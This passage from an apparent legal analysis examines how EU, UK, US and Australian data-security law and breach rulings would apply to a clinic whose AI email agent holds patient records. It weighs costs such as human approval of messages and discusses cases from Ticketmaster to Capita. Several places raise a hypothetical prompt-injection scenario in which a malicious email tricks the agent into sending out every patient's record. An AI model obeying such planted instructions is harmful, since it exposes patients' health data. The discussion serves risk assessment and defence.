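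Agents make this problem worse because suppliers often change the underlying models, so past experience soon goes out of date. Researchers can measure how often an attack succeeds in a test, but not how often someone will try it on a particular clinic. The clinic can't work out the risk from its own history either. At 2% a year, it would expect one full leak in fifty years, so after a decade without one it could hardly tell a 2% risk from a 1% risk. That difference was enough to reverse the result for human approval.

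The Sedona commentary replies that security professionals have established methods for estimating likelihood, though it concedes that these involve subjective judgment. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) counts human oversight among the burdens in Hand's formula and suggests that an AI system's own risk assessments could help to estimate the other two terms, the probability and size of the harm. A better reply is that many decisions do not need precise figures. The clinic's filter would be worth its price only if it prevented more than eight times as much harm as estimated, so the clinic can refuse it with some confidence. To decide on human approval, the clinic only needs to judge whether a reader would cut the yearly chance of a full leak by more than one percentage point. That is still a guess, but people who know the system can argue about it sensibly.

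In close cases the formula gives no reliable answer, and the outcome then depends largely on who has the burden of proof. A patient suing in negligence must show that the clinic failed to take reasonable care, so missing data will tend to help the clinic. Under the GDPR, the clinic, as controller, must be able to demonstrate that it complied, and it will struggle to do that if it never tried to estimate the risk.

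### Putting a price on privacy

The figure of €150 per patient is even easier to dispute than the probabilities. The Sedona commentary cites industry sources whose estimates run from $0.58 to $200 or more for each leaked record. If those amounts were in euros, human approval at the clinic would save anywhere from €348 to €120,000 or more a year. Even this range mostly leaves out what a patient loses when her employer learns of her illness, because the sources generally count costs to the breached organisations and their insurers.

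Multiplying an average harm of €150 by 40,000 patients also treats their harms as the same in kind and different only in amount. Most of the patients might suffer nothing worse than annoyance, while one whose violent former husband learned her new address could be in serious danger.

Hand had already made the general point in the Second Circuit's *Conway v. O'Brien* (1940), about a driver who cut a corner on a country road. He wrote that the seriousness of an injury and the interest a defendant must give up to avoid it generally cannot be measured, even in theory. Deciding between them therefore involves a "choice between incommensurables" (things with no common unit). The law leaves that choice to a jury because a jury is likely to reflect ordinary standards.

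The clinic should still include privacy in its calculation, because leaving it out would price it at zero and make every safeguard look too expensive. Legislators sometimes set a price. When the Sedona test was still a draft, JD Supra reported that California's privacy statute allowed damages of $100 to $750 per consumer for each incident, even though many victims suffer no injury. If those figures are read as euros, the clinic's approval step breaks even at exactly the lower one, and any higher figure in the range would require the step. A clinic could also start from the break-even figure and ask whether it would be willing to defend valuing each patient's secrets at less than €100.

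The clinic may be uncomfortable defending any figure in its memo. The Sedona commentary acknowledges that jurors react badly to purely numerical reasoning about risk, and cites *Grimshaw v Ford Motor Co.*, a 1981 California case in which Ford's internal cost-benefit analyses became evidence that it had known about dangers in a car's fuel system. English negligence claims rarely go before a jury, but a judge may also dislike a memo that treats patients' distress as a budget item. The clinic is still better off with a written assessment of the risk, provided the memo describes what could happen to people as well as the cost.

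### Whether rights can be traded against cost

A more fundamental criticism is that the formula adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. The clinic saves the wages, while the risk of exposure falls on its patients and on relatives and colleagues who never chose to deal with it. Wright, in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, argues that courts rarely mention this kind of test, that it almost never explains their decisions, and that they instead apply standards of justice that take account of people's rights and relationships. By Wright's count, Hand mentioned the test in only eleven opinions, all between 1938 and 1949, and did not apply it in any of them. *Carroll Towing* gives this some support, because Hand set out his algebra and then decided the case by asking what was "a fair requirement" of a barge owner. But he also weighed the danger of a busy harbour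 against the attendant's need to go ashore, so the formula at least describes the considerations he had in mind.

In 2014 the Article 29 Working Party, the group of EU data protection regulators that preceded the EDPB, said that a risk-based approach should make compliance "scalable and proportionate" but was not an alternative to established data protection rights, according to the law firm Hunton. In *Risk to the right to the protection of personal data*, Böröcz counts 75 uses of the word "risk" in the GDPR but finds no explanation of what a risk to a right is or how to assess it.

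The objection is weak when the formula is used to decide how much security to buy. Article 32 expressly mentions cost, and no clinic can reduce the chance of a leak to zero without giving up email, so some weighing is unavoidable. But the objection is strong when a clinic uses the same reasoning to escape its other duties. If the agent needs only a date and a phone number to move an appointment, the clinic may not give it ten years of medical history, even if restricting access would be expensive.

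Respecting that limit also changes the calculation. Suppose the agent could open only the records of the 2,000 patients with upcoming appointments. A full leak would then do €300,000 of harm instead of €6 million, and at the same 2% chance, the expected harm would drop from €120,000 a year to €6,000 even without human approval of messages. Human approval would reduce that by only another €4,500, so almost the only reason to spend €60,000 on it would be the misdirected emails it might catch.

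## Security duties and breach rulings in the EU and the UK

Suppose a malicious email tricks the clinic's agent into sending out every patient's record, after the clinic had decided against human approval because of the cost. A regulator or court in the EU or the UK would apply the same four articles of the GDPR to judge whether the clinic's security was good enough. Most decisions applying those articles concern hackers who broke into ordinary computer systems. One of the best known involves a chatbot, but none of the leading cases involves an AI agent.

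### What the four articles require

Article 5(1)(f) requires "appropriate security" for personal data. Controllers must guard against people who use the data without permission or unlawfully, and also against accidents that lose, destroy or damage it. The rule therefore covers an agent that deletes records by mistake as well as a thief who copies them. Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible for demonstrating compliance.

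Article 24 requires the controller to adopt technical and organisational measures that suit the processing and its risks, and to update them where necessary. A clinic that tested its agent thoroughly in January could be in breach by June if the supplier had replaced the model and the clinic had not retested the agent.

Article 25 applies earlier, while the controller is still choosing how to process the data. The controller must build data protection into the design and set defaults that use only the data each purpose needs. The default is wrong if the agent can read the whole mailbox and every record until someone restricts it. Article 25 binds only controllers, so the clinic is responsible even for a poor default that the developer chose. Regulators can still press developers directly. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary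 scheme in which technology companies discuss products with the Irish regulator before launching them in Europe.

Article 32 requires security measures that suit the risk, taking cost into account. Its examples include encryption, the ability to restore data after an incident, and regular testing of whether the safeguards work. Article 32 binds both processors and controllers, whereas Article 5 binds only controllers. The maximum fine also differs. It is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for a breach of Article 5, and €10 million or 2%, whichever is higher, for a breach of Article 32.

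The UK GDPR contains the same four articles with few changes. Under a duty that Parliament added to Article 25 in 2025, online services that children are likely to use must consider how best to protect them. In the EU, the European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would change when controllers must report a breach, but would not change the wording of Article 32. UK courts do not have to follow EU rulings made after 2020, but they may take them into account and have good reason to, because the two laws share much of their wording.

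### What a leak proves

In July 2019 the media reported that hackers had broken into the computers of Bulgaria's tax agency and published personal data online. The theft affected more than six million people, and several hundred of them sued. One asked for 1,000 leva, about €510, because she feared that someone would misuse her data. A court in Sofia dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency's security was at fault. Questions raised in her appeal led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21, 2023).

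The Court ruled for the agency on one important point, holding that a leak to outsiders does not by itself show that the controller's measures were inappropriate. The GDPR requires controllers to manage risk and "in no way purports to eliminate the risks" of a breach. The Court also reasoned that a duty to demonstrate good security would make no sense if controllers had to prevent every leak.

The agency lost on the burden of proof, which probably matters more in practice. The Court held that the controller must prove its measures were appropriate, even when someone sues it for compensation, because the right to compensation would otherwise lose much of its effect. Joan Pryce has never seen the settings of the clinic's agent, and under this rule she does not have to prove what was wrong with them.

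A court must then examine the measures in two stages. It first identifies the risks that the processing creates, along with their likelihood and severity, and then asks whether the measures suited those risks. The controller has some discretion, but the court must look beyond the controller's intentions to what the measures were, how the controller applied them and what effect they had. For the clinic, the limits on the agent's login would therefore count for more than any written instruction. An expert's report would not automatically settle the matter, and the court might not need one if an independent authority had recently reviewed the clinic's security.

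The agency also argued that it should not be liable for a crime committed by outsiders. The Court of Justice agreed only in part, holding that a controller is responsible if it made the theft possible by neglecting its own duties, unless it can prove that the neglect did not cause the harm. If the clinic's agent obeyed a malicious email, the clinic would have to prove that its safeguards were appropriate, or that better ones would have made no difference.

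Six weeks later, in C-687/21, *MediaMarktSaturn*, the Court considered a mistake by shop staff. A man had bought a household appliance on credit from a German electronics shop. Another customer jumped the queue, and staff handed him the appliance and paperwork showing the buyer's address, income and bank details. Staff got the documents back within half an hour. The Court held that the mistake did not prove that the shop's measures were inappropriate, though such a mistake can result from carelessness or poor organisation. Again, the controller had to prove that its security was adequate.

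This is the closest precedent for an agent that sends Joan Pryce's medication list to the other Pryce. The clinic can argue that one misdirected email proves no more than one misplaced folder. But that argument is weaker for an agent than for a shop assistant, whose lapse on a busy afternoon may never happen again. The same software with the same settings answers every patient, so if it confuses two people who share a surname, it will probably do so again. A court would want to know whether anyone had tested for that.

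The Court demanded more in December 2025, in C-492/23, *Russmedia*. Someone had posted an advertisement on a Romanian website that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and phone number. The site removed it within an hour, but other sites had already copied it. The Court held that the site's operator was a controller and had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them, check whether the advertiser was the person described, and take security measures against copying. An email to one patient reaches far fewer people than a public advertisement, so the clinic may not have to screen every reply. But health data is also legally sensitive, and a patient's lawyer could cite *Russmedia* to argue that the clinic should check replies containing it before sending them.

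### Fault as a condition for fines

To fine the clinic, a regulator must also show that the clinic infringed the GDPR intentionally or negligently. The Court set out this requirement in C-807/21, *Deutsche Wohnen*, which it decided on the same day as the Lithuanian app case. Berlin's data protection regulator had fined a large landlord about €14.4 million over its storage of tenants' data. The landlord objected that the regulator had not identified an individual who was at fault, as German law required. The Court held that the GDPR does not require the regulator to identify one. It is enough that the company could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, whether or not it realised that it was breaking the GDPR.

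The clinic could not avoid a fine by showing that no human had sent the email, although a regulator would need to show more than that it went to the wrong person. Negligence would be easy to establish if staff had complained for weeks that the agent was mixing up patients and the clinic had left it running.

### Ticketmaster and its supplier's chatbot

Ticketmaster used a chatbot to answer customers' questions on its website, and chose to include it on the payment page. The chatbot's supplier, Inbenta, hosted the code on its own servers. According to the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2020), an attacker altered the code in 2018 so that it copied what customers typed, including card numbers and security codes. Ticketmaster warned 9.4 million people in Europe that the breach might have affected them, and Barclays alone reported about 60,000 compromised cards.

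Ticketmaster had plenty of warning. In April 2018 about 50 customers of the bank Monzo reported fraud. One had mistyped a card's expiry date on Ticketmaster's site, and a thief later tried to use the card with the same wrong date. In May Ticketmaster assured a Twitter user that the suspicious code was "not a virus". The user replied that an extra line in the code sent information to an outsider. Ticketmaster took about nine weeks from Monzo's report to put a payment through its own page and watch where the data went.

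Ticketmaster offered a defence that the clinic might also try. It said that Inbenta was a reputable specialist with an ISO 27001 security certificate and had promised in its contract to keep the software free of malware. It also said that nobody could have foreseen such a novel attack. The ICO gave the certificate little weight and did not accept the contract as a substitute for technical protection. Ticketmaster had not assessed the risk of putting outside code on its payment page. Its last completed security review of Inbenta before the breach was in 2013, and it could not see when Inbenta changed the code. In answer to the claim that the attack was unforeseeable, the ICO listed twelve publications about this type of risk, including a 2014 blog post and an answer on a programmers' forum.

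The ICO said it had to avoid hindsight, but twelve publications found after the event may look like hindsight. It accepted that not every breach of security is an infringement, and it did not expect Ticketmaster to inspect Inbenta's source code. Its most persuasive point was that Ticketmaster could have left the chatbot off the payment page, because customers do not need one to make a payment.

The £1.25 million fine covered only the last four weeks of the breach, because the GDPR did not apply until 25 May 2018. Ticketmaster appealed, and the tribunal agreed to put the case on hold (Simmons & Simmons, *Ticketmaster data breach fine*, 2021). The company then settled with more than 1,000 customers without accepting liability (Clark, *Ticketmaster settles UK data breach class action lawsuit*, 2022), and later settled with Inbenta. It eventually dropped its appeal and paid the fine (Decision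 Marketing, *Ticketmaster drops GDPR appeal and pays £1.25m fine*), so no tribunal ruled on the ICO's reasoning.

The clinic's agent resembles that chatbot, but has more access. It depends on a supplier that can change the software overnight, and it works where patients disclose their most sensitive information. Under the ICO's approach, the clinic should ask which tasks really need the agent. It could direct test results and card payments to a separate mailbox that only staff can open. It would also need a way to learn when the supplier had changed the model. If a patient complained about a strange reply, the clinic could not simply ask the supplier whether anything was wrong and pass on the answer.

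### Advanced and the unprotected login

Advanced Computer Software Group supplies software to the NHS and other healthcare providers and processes patients' data for them. According to Taylor Wessing's *The ICO's first processor fine*, hackers entered the systems of its health and care subsidiary in August 2022 using valid login details for a customer account. The account lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. The ICO's *Advanced Computer Software Group Limited* (2025) states that the company's security failings put the information of 79,404 people at risk. For 890 people receiving care, this included information about how to enter their homes, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Information Commissioner's Office issued final decision to fine GBP 3.07 million*.

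The attack also locked doctors and other staff out of patients' records and disrupted the NHS 111 telephone service, according to The Doctor's *ICO fines IT firm for data breach*. Appropriate security includes keeping data available to the people who need it, so a clinic could be in breach if its agent corrupted the appointment book, even if no outsider had read it.

Advanced used multi-factor authentication inconsistently, and the ICO also criticised its vulnerability scanning. The regulator first proposed a fine of about £6 million. Advanced agreed to pay £3.07 million and not to appeal, according to the ICO's *Software provider fined £3m following 2022 ransomware attack* (2025).

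This was the ICO's first fine on a processor. A company that hosts the clinic's agent would have the same duty to secure the data, but the clinic would keep its own responsibilities. The GDPR allows a controller to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of good security, so the clinic should at least ask how the company protects its logins.

Agents make Advanced's mistake easier to repeat. An agent that works at night cannot read a code from a phone, so whoever sets it up may give it a permanent access key with no second check. Anyone who stole the key could read patients' records as though they were the agent. The clinic and its supplier should have an equivalent safeguard, such as keys that expire within minutes and work only from the supplier's servers, though the fine does not mean that every agent needs a phone code. The people who change the agent's settings do have phones,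 so leaving their accounts without a second check would be hard to justify.

### Capita and the 58-hour delay

The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) describes an attack on Capita, which runs services such as pension administration for other organisations. At 7.52 am on 22 March 2023, a malicious file reached an employee's computer. Capita's systems raised a high-priority alert eight minutes later. By 12.21 pm the attacker was using an administrator's account with extensive control over the network. Capita took 58 hours to isolate the computer, against a target of one hour. A week after the first alert, the attacker began copying nearly a terabyte of data, and then locked staff out.

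The attacker stole data about 6.6 million people, including some health information and criminal records. The ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025) criticises the company for not dividing its administrator accounts into tiers, which stops someone who captures one account from reaching everything else. Capita had received at least three warnings about this weakness. Its security team was also too small, often with one analyst on a shift, according to Ropes & Gray's *UK's ICO issues a £14 million fine for poor data security*. The law firm adds that the ICO believed isolating the computer within four hours would probably have prevented the theft. Capita had tools that could have responded quickly, but had not set them up to do so.

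The regulator first proposed fining Capita a total of £45 million. Capita pointed to the improvements it had made since the breach and the support it had given the people affected. It then admitted liability and settled for £14 million. The parent company paid £8 million as a controller, and its pensions subsidiary paid £6 million as a processor. Capita was accredited under ISO 27001, the standard Ticketmaster had cited in Inbenta's favour.

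If the clinic lends its agent the practice manager's account, it repeats Capita's first failing on a small scale. Slow responses are harder for a small practice to avoid. If an alert arrives at 8 p.m. on Friday and nobody acts for 58 hours, an agent could have sent thousands of emails by 6 a.m. on Monday. The clinic cannot employ night-time analysts, but it could set the agent to stop automatically when it opens far more records than usual, and to wait for a person to restart it.

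The ICO would probably not hold the clinic to the standard it applied to Capita. It judged Capita by controls meant for large organisations, partly because Capita has its own security experts and sells security monitoring to others. But a small clinic would still struggle to explain why it ignored three warnings.

The clinic also cannot use these fines to put a monetary value on a patient's privacy. They work out at about 13 pence for each person Ticketmaster warned, £2.10 for each person in the Capita breach and £39 for each in the Advanced breach. The ICO considers the seriousness of the failings, the organisation's conduct and often its turnover, and may reduce the fine in a settlement.

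Settlements also leave the regulator's view of appropriate security untested. Doorstep Dispensaree, a pharmacy business, instead appealed after the ICO fined it £275,000 over insecure patient documents. A tribunal reduced the fine to £92,000 because there were far fewer documents than the ICO had thought (JD Supra, *English Court reviews the ICO's first GDPR fine (again)*). The company then argued that the ICO should have had the burden of proof in that appeal, but the Court of Appeal upheld the reduced fine in December 2024.

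### Whether care is a defence

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe data protection as "outcome-based". The controller must achieve certain results and, at least in theory, the reason for any failure is irrelevant. If this applied to security, the clinic's precautions would not matter once an email had reached the wrong Pryce.

The wording of C-340/21 in effect describes a duty of care. The Court of Justice said that Articles 24 and 32 of the GDPR "merely require" measures intended to avoid breaches as far as possible. A controller that proves its measures were appropriate has complied with those articles, even if attackers got in.

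Reed and colleagues take their examples from other parts of the GDPR. Italy's regulator temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023 because, on their account, it was including personal data in its answers without a legitimate ground. Several regulators acted against Clearview AI, which had collected more than three billion images of faces. The Dutch tax authority had used software that marked benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. It argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch regulator rejected that argument. All these cases concerned uses of data that the law did not allow, rather than failures to keep intruders out, and more careful engineering would not have made those uses lawful.

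If the clinic's agent sends Joan Pryce's medication list to the wrong person, the clinic can defend itself by proving that its safeguards were appropriate. But even excellent encryption would not be a defence to a complaint that the agent reads ten years of notes to move an appointment. Care would still help protect the clinic from a fine, because a fine requires fault, but a regulator could order the clinic to stop the practice without proving fault.

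Reed and colleagues think regulators' guidance and enforcement policies have softened the duty in practice to "due diligence", which they place above reasonable care but below an absolute obligation. The security duty is softer even without lenient regulators, because Article 32 itself requires only "appropriate" measures. But Reed and colleagues are right that the duty is stricter than negligence. The Court places the burden of proof on controllers to give them an incentive to do "everything in their power" to prevent unlawful processing.

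Advocate General Pitruzzella, an adviser to the Court, had proposed much the same approach before the ruling. SCL's *Advocate General says that unlawful access to personal data by third parties* reports that he would have courts balance people's interests against the controller's economic interests and technological capacity. He described the result as liability for "presumed fault", which is a better label than "outcome-based". A clinic that took sensible precautions but kept no record of them could therefore defeat Joan Pryce's claim in negligence and lose to her under the GDPR on the same facts.

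## Security duties and breach rulings in the United States and Australia

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, so an American clinic would have to satisfy several sets of rules. Its patients could sue it for negligence under state law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, could treat poor security as an unfair business practice. About half the states require "reasonable" security by statute, and a few give a defence to organisations that follow a recognised security framework. Most medical practices must also follow federal rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which require "reasonable and appropriate" safeguards but do not let patients sue under them.

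Australia has one national Privacy Act, which requires organisations to take reasonable steps to protect personal information. It exempts most small businesses but not private health providers, so it would apply to the clinic.

None of these laws defines reasonable care for an AI agent. Och, in *Negligence & AI*, expects American courts to piece the standard together from industry practice, voluntary frameworks, expert testimony and the defendant's own policies. A patient's lawyer could use a well-meaning clinic's policy against it if the policy says that staff review every message the agent sends, but nobody does. Och advises adopting realistic policies and being able to show that staff follow them.

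### A duty to protect stored data

The leading state ruling on negligence arose from a data theft at UPMC, a hospital group in Pittsburgh. According to the employees who sued in 2014, thieves took the names, Social Security numbers and bank details of all 62,000 current and former staff, and used the data to file false tax returns. UPMC had required employees to provide this information as a condition of their jobs. The employees alleged that UPMC had neglected encryption, firewalls and login checks.

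Two lower courts rejected the claim. The trial judge feared hundreds of thousands of lawsuits, found no accepted standard of care for data security, and regarded UPMC as another victim of the crime. The judges on the first appeal thought it unnecessary to make employers spend heavily on security when no amount of spending could prevent every breach.

The employees won in *Dittman v. UPMC*, which the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania decided in November 2018. The court said it was applying an old duty to new facts. Anyone whose actions create a risk to others must take reasonable care to protect them from it, and UPMC had created a risk by collecting the data and storing it on internet-connected computers without adequate protection. The thieves' crime did not remove the duty, because a criminal might be expected to exploit such weaknesses. Over UPMC's objection, the court also allowed the employees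 to claim purely financial losses in negligence, because the duty came from the general law and not from a contract.

Ropes & Gray (2019) described the ruling as the first by a state supreme court to formally recognise such a duty. At that stage the court had to assume that the employees' allegations were true, so it did not decide whether UPMC had been careless. The case later settled.

*Dittman* concerned employees, but its reasoning applies equally to patients. The clinic collects their data, and connecting an agent to the records is a further act that creates risk. The ruling would most help a patient who lost money to fraud. It would help Joan Pryce less if the agent sent her medication list to a colleague, because she would have suffered embarrassment but no financial loss.

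Other states have been less receptive to such claims. In *McConnell v. Georgia Department of Labor*, decided six months after *Dittman*, a state employee had accidentally emailed a spreadsheet with the social security numbers of more than 4,000 people to about 1,000 recipients. An AI agent might make a similar mistake. Georgia's Supreme Court found no general duty in Georgia law to safeguard such information, so a misdirected email could support a negligence claim in Pennsylvania but not in Georgia.

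### When poor security is an unfair practice

The FTC has brought cases over weak data security since 2005. Most have ended in settlements, but the hotel company Wyndham contested its case. Hackers broke into Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC, they obtained card details from more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. The FTC alleged that Wyndham let hotels store card details in readable text and used no firewalls at critical points in its network. At one hotel, the username and password for remote access were both "micros", the name of the software's developer. After the first attack, Wyndham allegedly failed to watch for the same malware, which later turned up on more than thirty hotels' systems.

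Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, interpreted this as a cost-benefit analysis. A judge should consider the probability and size of the harm at a given level of security, and what stronger security would cost consumers.

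This closely resembles Learned Hand's formula, but Hand counted the burden on the barge's owner, while the Third Circuit referred to costs that reach consumers. The €60,000 cost of having people approve the clinic's messages would matter mainly if it raised fees or slowed replies. The FTC can also act before a leak, because likely injury is enough.

Wyndham argued that it had not been told which security measures the law required. The judges accepted that there would be borderline cases, but held that a company is not entitled to a rule precise enough to eliminate them. It was enough that Wyndham could have foreseen that a court might find its conduct unfair, and after the second attack this should have been "painfully clear". The FTC had also published a 2007 guidebook advising against many of the alleged practices, and had published complaints against other companies with similar failings.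 The judges were less comfortable relying on the complaints. When they asked how a business in 2008 would have known to read them, the FTC answered only that a careful company lawyer follows what the agency does.

The ruling let the FTC's case continue but did not decide whether Wyndham's security was unfair, and the company settled that December. The court's emphasis on repeated breaches is the most useful part for anyone deploying an agent. A clinic might persuade a court that its first leak through a malicious email was a borderline case, but it would have little chance of doing so for a second leak if it had switched the agent back on with the same permissions.

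### An order to be reasonable

The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company disobeys, so the order's wording matters. The FTC lost its case against LabMD, a laboratory that tested for cancer, because of how the order was worded.

Around 2005, someone installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on the computer of LabMD's billing manager, against company policy. The manager set it to share her documents folder, which exposed a 1,718-page file containing the personal information of 9,300 people. In 2008 the security company Tiversa downloaded the file and offered to sell LabMD its services. LabMD refused, and in 2009 Tiversa arranged for the FTC to receive the file.

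An administrative judge dismissed the FTC's complaint against LabMD because the agency had not proved that the security lapse caused, or was likely to cause, substantial injury. The agency's commissioners overruled him and ordered LabMD, which had by then closed, to adopt a "reasonably designed" security programme. The order was to remain in force for at least twenty years.

In *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, set aside the FTC's order against LabMD. The court said the FTC's standard apparently came from negligence law, and it assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's carelessness was an unfair practice. But the order did not prohibit anything specific. It required LabMD to replace its whole data-security programme with one that met, in the words of Justia's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*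 (2018), an "indeterminable standard of reasonableness". A judge could not fairly punish a company for lacking a safeguard that the order did not specify. The court suggested that a narrower order might have been enforceable, such as one requiring LabMD to prevent employees from installing unauthorised programs.

*Wyndham* and *LabMD* can be reconciled. Under *Wyndham*, a company can be liable for falling below a general standard, but under *LabMD*, an order that carries penalties must tell the company what to do. If the FTC ordered the clinic to run its agent "reasonably", the clinic could object that it did not know what the order required. It could hardly make that objection to an order that forbade the agent to send attachments without a person's approval.

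Boshell argues in *The LabMD Case and the Evolving Concept of "Reasonable Security"* that the LabMD decision casts doubt on the FTC's existing orders and on its ability to define reasonable security case by case. The first point was well founded, and in 2019 the agency began writing more specific orders. The second goes further than the ruling, because the court assumed that negligent security could be unfair and objected only to the remedy.

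### California's damages and audits

The law firm Mintz explains that California requires businesses to maintain reasonable security and to impose that duty by contract on outside companies that receive personal information from them. If a lack of reasonable security leads to the theft or disclosure of certain personal information, consumers can each claim $100 to $750 per incident, or their actual losses if higher, according to the statute's text on FindLaw. The amounts rise with inflation. A consumer who seeks the statutory amount rather than actual losses must first give the business 30 days to cure the violation. But improving security after a breach does not count as a cure under the statute, which Greenberg Traurig's *Sec. 16. Personal Information Security Breaches* reproduces.

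These damages come from the California Consumer Privacy Act, which would probably not apply to the clinic's patient records. It covers mainly larger businesses and exempts medical information that other health privacy laws protect. One of those laws, the Confidentiality of Medical Information Act, is harsher because it lets a patient claim $1,000 from a provider that negligently releases her medical information, without showing harm. California courts have required proof that an unauthorised person actually viewed the records, which defeats many claims over stolen computers. Joan Pryce could easily prove this, because the other Pryce read her list and told people about it, but she would still have to prove that the clinic was negligent.

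Since 1 January 2026, California has also required some businesses to have their cybersecurity audited every year. According to Data Protection Report's *Getting ready for California's new cybersecurity audit requirements* (2026), the rules apply to any business covered by the privacy act that earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. They also apply to a business with revenue above $25 million that handles either the personal information of at least 250,000 consumers or households, or the sensitive personal information of at least 50,000 consumers. Businesses with revenue above $100 million must complete their first audit, covering 2027, by April 2028. Those with revenue between $50 million and $100 million have until April 2029, and smaller ones until April 2030.

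The auditor may be an employee but must be qualified and independent. Wilson Elser's *California's CCPA New Cybersecurity Audit Rules* adds that the findings must rest on specific evidence, not managers' assurances. The auditor considers whichever of 18 security components apply to the business, including multi-factor authentication, encryption, network monitoring, log management, staff training, oversight of suppliers and incident response. The written report must describe any weaknesses and give a plan and timetable for fixing them. The business certifies to the state's privacy agency that it has completed the audit, but need not routinely submit the report. It must keep the relevant documents for at least five years.

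Several components of the rules apply to AI agents, although the rules do not single them out. Wyrick Robbins' *California's New CCPA Cybersecurity Audit Regulations* lists one that limits access to the "individuals, accounts, or applications that need it". An agent is an application that usually has an account, so an auditor should ask why a booking agent can open ten years of medical notes, and pointing to a policy document would not answer that question.

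Dempsey argues in IAPP's *California adopts cybersecurity audit rule outlining 'reasonable' cybersecurity* that the list is in effect the agency's definition of reasonable security. But Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) emphasises that the rules are not prescriptive and some components will be irrelevant to some businesses. Leaving out a component would therefore not prove carelessness, but a business would need a good reason for doing so. A small clinic exempt from the audits could use the list as a free guide to what a regulator considers important.

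Ropes & Gray's *California's CCPA Cybersecurity Audit Rule Takes Effect* (2026) predicts that the audit reports will become key documents in investigations and lawsuits after attacks, and recommends a practice audit under a lawyer's supervision. If an auditor wrote in 2028 that an agent had too much access, and the business did nothing before a leak in 2029, it could hardly claim that the leak was unforeseeable. Businesses may therefore press their auditors to describe problems vaguely, which would defeat the purpose of the audit.

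### Following a framework as a defence

Some US states give legal protection to organisations that follow a published security standard. Ohio passed the first such law in 2018. It gives a defendant a defence to a negligence claim over a data breach if it had a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a listed framework. The list includes the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's Cybersecurity Framework and the ISO 27000 family of standards. A medical practice can rely on the HIPAA security rules. The defendant has to prove that it conformed, so holding a certificate may not be enough.

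Utah and Iowa have similar laws. The laws in Connecticut and Texas protect a defendant only from punitive damages. The Texas law, in force since September 2025, covers businesses with fewer than 250 employees. For those with fewer than 20, it requires only simple measures such as password rules and staff training. A clinic with six staff could meet that standard cheaply, but would still have to compensate patients for their losses if it had been negligent.

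Supporters of these laws can fairly say that they give small organisations a clear target, which *Wyndham* did not. But most frameworks were designed for ordinary networks, not agents. They cover restricting access and keeping logs, but may not cover how to stop an agent from obeying instructions in a stranger's email. In Ohio, a clinic that fully conformed to such a framework might have a complete defence even if it had never tested for that attack. By contrast, the ICO gave little weight to the ISO certificate held by Ticketmaster's chatbot supplier.

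Ohio's defence may also not cover the agent's most likely mistake. The law counts an incident as a data breach only if it creates a material risk of identity theft or other fraud. Sending Joan Pryce's medication list to the wrong patient would probably not create that risk, so the clinic would have to defend itself under the ordinary rules of negligence.

### Australia's first privacy penalty

On 19 December 2021 Australian Clinical Labs, one of the country's largest private pathology companies, bought the assets of Medlab, a smaller business whose tests included fertility assessments and checks for sexually transmitted infections. By 25 February 2022, a criminal group called Quantum had broken into Medlab's computers and demanded a ransom. It took 86 gigabytes of data, including health information, and later published it on the dark web. The breach affected more than 223,000 people.

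The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Information Commissioner v Australian Clinical Labs Limited (No 2)* (2025) describes many security weaknesses at Medlab. Its files were unencrypted, its firewalls kept only an hour of logs, and one server ran a version of Windows that Microsoft had stopped supporting two years earlier. Staff could connect remotely without multi-factor authentication. The Medlab manager first put in charge of responding to the cyberattack had no training in handling one, and the instructions she received covered technology that Medlab did not use.

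Australian Clinical Labs relied heavily on an outside security firm, StickmanCyber. On the first night, the firm dismissed the threat to publish data as "merely a scare tactic" and suggested preparing a statement that no data had been lost. It then monitored only three of at least 127 affected computers. In March the government's cyber security centre warned the company that Medlab might have suffered a ransomware attack, and the company replied that it did not believe any data had been taken. In June the centre told the company that the data was online.

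Justice Halley was the first judge to interpret the duty to take "such steps as are reasonable in the circumstances". He held that the test is objective. The circumstances include how sensitive the information is, how much harm a leak could do, the organisation's size and sophistication, the threats it faces and any earlier attacks. Drawing on cases about similar wording in company law, he said that a court must consider whether the organisation's steps were reasonable as a whole. The organisation need not find the best possible steps or take every reasonable one. It cannot meet the duty just by handing it to someone else.

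Australian Clinical Labs admitted that it had broken the Privacy Act in three ways, and agreed with the regulator on a total penalty of A$5.8 million. The court approved the following division:

- A$4.2 million for failing to take reasonable steps to protect the data
- A$800,000 for failing to carry out a reasonable and prompt assessment of whether a notifiable breach had occurred
- A$800,000 for failing to notify the regulator as soon as practicable

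The company also paid A$400,000 towards the regulator's costs. Because the judge counted a separate violation for each person, the theoretical maximum for the security failings alone was about A$495 billion. The A$4.2 million penalty for them came to less than A$19 a person. Justice Halley said that, judged on the seriousness of the case alone, A$5.8 million would seem too low. He approved it partly because the company had cooperated, apologised, gained nothing from its failings and begun to improve its security before the attack.

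The clinic could learn most from the timing of the attack. Australian Clinical Labs had owned Medlab's systems for about ten weeks when the attack came to light, and planned to absorb them into its own by the end of June. A clinic takes a similar risk if it connects a new agent to every record and plans to restrict the agent's permissions in six months. Like Ticketmaster, it would gain little by blaming its supplier after a breach.

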